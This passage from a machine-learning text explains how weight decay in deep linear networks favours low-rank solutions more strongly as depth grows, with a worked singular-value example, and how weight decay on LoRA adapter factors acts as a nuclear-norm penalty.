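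The theory can also guide the design of networks that people train by gradient descent. The penalty formula for deep linear networks shows how depth changes the effect of weight decay. With two layers, a matrix with one singular value of 2 and a matrix with two singular values of 1 both have a penalty of 2. The first matrix's penalty is 21% lower than the second's with three layers, and 43% lower with ten. Weight decay therefore favours low-rank solutions more strongly as depth increases. The duality gap does not prevent this result from applying to the global optimum of standard networks.

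Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Feng and Pilanci used for their baselines, leave a weight matrix frozen and add a trainable product of two thin matrices. When training reaches a minimum, weight decay on the two thin matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, so it favours low-rank changes to the weights. With the baseline settings above, though, weight decay would have almost no time to produce that effect. Getting it would require a much stronger penalty or much longer training.
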